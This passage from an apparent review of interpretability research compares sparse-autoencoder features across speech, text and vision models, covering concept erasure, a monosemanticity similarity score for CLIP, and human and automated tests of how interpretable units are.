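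The overlap rule also finds duplicates more easily in text than in audio, because two features for the same word fire on the same token, while two for the same sound may start firing a frame apart. The share of features with a duplicate depends on the recordings too. In Whisper's first layer, it was 13 per cent on speech and 22 per cent on music.

The overlap between layers depends on how far apart the layers are. The last audio comparison spans two layers, while the earlier ones span three, which may contribute to the sharp rise at the end. Neither measure tests monosemanticity, because two features that both respond only to /s/ are duplicates even though each is monosemantic.

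### Erasing a concept from speech and from text

Aparin and colleagues also write that erasing a speech concept takes hundreds to thousands of features, while erasing a concept such as gender or occupation from text takes tens. Erasing the spoken letter "A" took 1,152 features, or a few hundred with a different classifier, and erasing accent information took about 2,000.

For the text figure, they cite Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. That study is about hazardous biology, not gender or occupation, and its test was very different:

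| | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The letter "A" in HuBERT | Answers to biology questions in Gemma |
| Change to the features | Removed | Set to a large negative value whenever they fire |
| Counts as erased when | A newly trained classifier cannot recognise the letter | The model stops choosing the right answer |

Farrell and colleagues found that setting features to zero was ineffective. In one example, the model still gave the right answer with probability above 0.99 after they zeroed the feature, and it gave a wrong answer only when they set the feature to about −20. Changing 10 to 20 features this way removed a significant share of the correct answers. But they note that the knowledge remains in the model's weights. A classifier trained on the other features would very likely still recognise biology text, so nothing would have been erased by the standard used for HuBERT.

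In one of the two models, random directions worked as well as the features' own directions. The features in that model may have mainly detected the topic, and any large disturbance may have been enough to spoil the answer.

In a closer audio counterpart, Aparin and colleagues tried to stop Whisper from mistaking other sounds for speech. Whisper made this mistake on an average of 37 per cent of recordings across three collections without speech. Passing its activity through the dictionary without shifting any features lowered this to 30 per cent. Shifting 10 features lowered it to 19 per cent, and shifting 100 features by a smaller amount lowered it to about 11 per cent. Errors in transcribing real speech barely increased.

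When the test measures a change in the model's behaviour, tens of features can have a large effect in audio models too. The contrast between "tens" and "thousands" is mostly due to the use of different tests. A fair comparison would remove features from both kinds of model in the same way, then train the same classifier on what was left, with the same penalty and number of examples.

### A similarity score for images

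Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured how alike the images are that activate a feature. They studied CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one vector space. For images n and m, let s_nm be the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and let a_n and a_m be the feature's activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is a weighted average over all pairs of different images:

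MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

(The paper's formula divides by the number of pairs, but that would put every sparse feature near zero, so the published scores only make sense as a weighted average.)

Suppose a feature fires at 1 on two images of parrots and at 0.2 on an image of a ruler. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.1 with the ruler. The plain average of the three similarities is 0.37, while the weighted score is 0.67, because the ruler activates the feature only weakly. The weighted score uses the whole activation range, unlike a score based on the top four clips.

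The highest score for any of CLIP's original units was 0.01, compared with 0.57 to 1.00 for the best feature in each dictionary. The averages for the last layer are more informative, and they depend heavily on the model that supplies the embeddings:

| Embeddings from | Original units | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, an image model | 0.0135 | 0.12–0.23 |
| A smaller CLIP model | 0.48 | 0.54–0.62 |

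The original units, which Pach and colleagues call neurons, are coordinates of the residual stream or of the final output, like the raw activations in Faisal and colleagues' comparison. The score also puts them at a disadvantage, because a typical coordinate is probably around 0.5 on most images after rescaling. Nearly every pair of images then counts, and the score is close to the average similarity of two random images. This would explain why the original units score almost exactly the same in every layer. Counting only each coordinate's strongest activations would be fairer.

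The researchers also asked 71 people to compare the top 16 images of two units and choose the set whose images looked more similar and focused on one thing. On 1,000 pairs, the majority choice agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was 56 per cent when the two scores were within 0.1 of each other. When the scores were furthest apart, it was 93.5 per cent according to the main text and 100 per cent according to the appendix. Rankings from CLIP embeddings agreed with people about as well as those from DINOv2. The score is a reasonable way to rank units, but a value of 0.5 has no fixed meaning, so an audio score of 0.5 cannot be compared with an image score of 0.5.

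An audio version of the score would need embeddings that distinguish both phones and sound events. CLAP probably confuses phones, while a model trained on phones may give rain and applause similar embeddings. Researchers could use both and put their similarities on a common scale by converting each one to a percentile among random pairs. They should first check that two /s/ sounds from different speakers have more similar embeddings than an /s/ and an /m/ from one speaker. The embeddings should come from a model other than the one under study, or the score would partly measure that model's consistency with itself.

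Audio clips are also harder to use than whole images because an audio feature fires on particular frames. Pach and colleagues had one vector per image, but an audio embedding has to represent only the moment when the feature fires.

### Human tests of vision units

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a much larger human study. It covered 767 units from nine vision models, with about 30 people judging each unit. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more.

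Participants were right about 80 per cent of the time when they saw the most extreme images, and newer or larger models did no better. In a follow-up on two models, the new images came from the 99th percentile of activations instead, and accuracy dropped sharply. Units that were easy with the most extreme images were not necessarily easy with these. The 80 per cent figure therefore overstates how well people understood the units.

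Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, an image-similarity model tuned to human judgements. The resulting scores correlated at 0.80 with the human scores, close to the estimated maximum of 0.82 given the noise in the human data. In a first test on sparse autoencoders, they found no systematic difference in interpretability between the features and the original layer, whereas Pach and colleagues found a large gap. One likely reason is that the DreamSim test used only images that produced extreme activations, so it did not penalise units with many middling activations.

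Later work has moved towards sparse features. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses them to compare vision models, to avoid the mixed responses of neurons. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 people judged whether features and neurons were interpretable, answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". These ratings have no chance level, so they cannot be converted into choice-test scores.

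An audio version of the choice test would need to use fewer than 18 examples, because listeners cannot take in clips at a glance as they can images. It would also have to do without "least activating" clips, which are not meaningful for sparse features. To automate the test, researchers would need an audio counterpart to DreamSim, trained on human judgements of how similar sounds are, including speech sounds from different voices.

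### Mixed features or poor hearing

One explanation for the gap is that speech models spread information over many cues. Aparin and colleagues point out that an accent depends on individual sounds, rhythm and intonation. This could make features less monosemantic, but it doesn't have to, because an accent could involve 500 features that each respond to one narrow thing, such as a particular kind of "r". To show that audio features are less monosemantic, researchers would have to find that single audio features respond to unrelated sounds more often than single text features respond to unrelated text.

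For vision models, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores how clear the common theme of a unit's examples is separately from whether the examples contain several distinct themes. This distinction is useful because low clarity alone could mean that the theme is hard to recognise, while several distinct themes would be direct evidence of polysemanticity.

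The other explanation is that the judges are bad at recognizing sounds. The evidence for this is better, at least for phones, because Gemini missed most of the mispronunciations in sentences and passages. But it scored perfectly on a few phone features, so poor recognition may not explain every low score.

Several experiments could separate the two explanations:

| Experiment | Result if features are mixed | Result if the judge hears poorly |
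|---|---|---|
| Give the judge marked phones and words instead of clips | Audio scores stay near 0.65 | Audio scores rise towards 0.92 |
| Read the text examples aloud and judge the text labels by ear | Text scores stay near 0.92 | Text scores fall towards 0.65 |
| Count the phones on which each speech feature fires | Activity falls on unrelated phones | Activity falls on one phone or a natural class |

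For the first experiment, researchers should also write new labels from the marked phones, because even a judge that reads perfectly would reject a wrong label. The second experiment needs clips centred on the marked word, with the mark removed. The third should also count neighbouring phones, so that a feature for "the sound after /s/" does not look mixed.

The results may well fall in between. If marked phones raised the average for phone features from 0.65 to 0.80, the labelling and judging would account for a little over half of the gap with text features. Features for voices, emotions and noises would need a separate test with human listeners, because a transcript leaves out what these features respond to.
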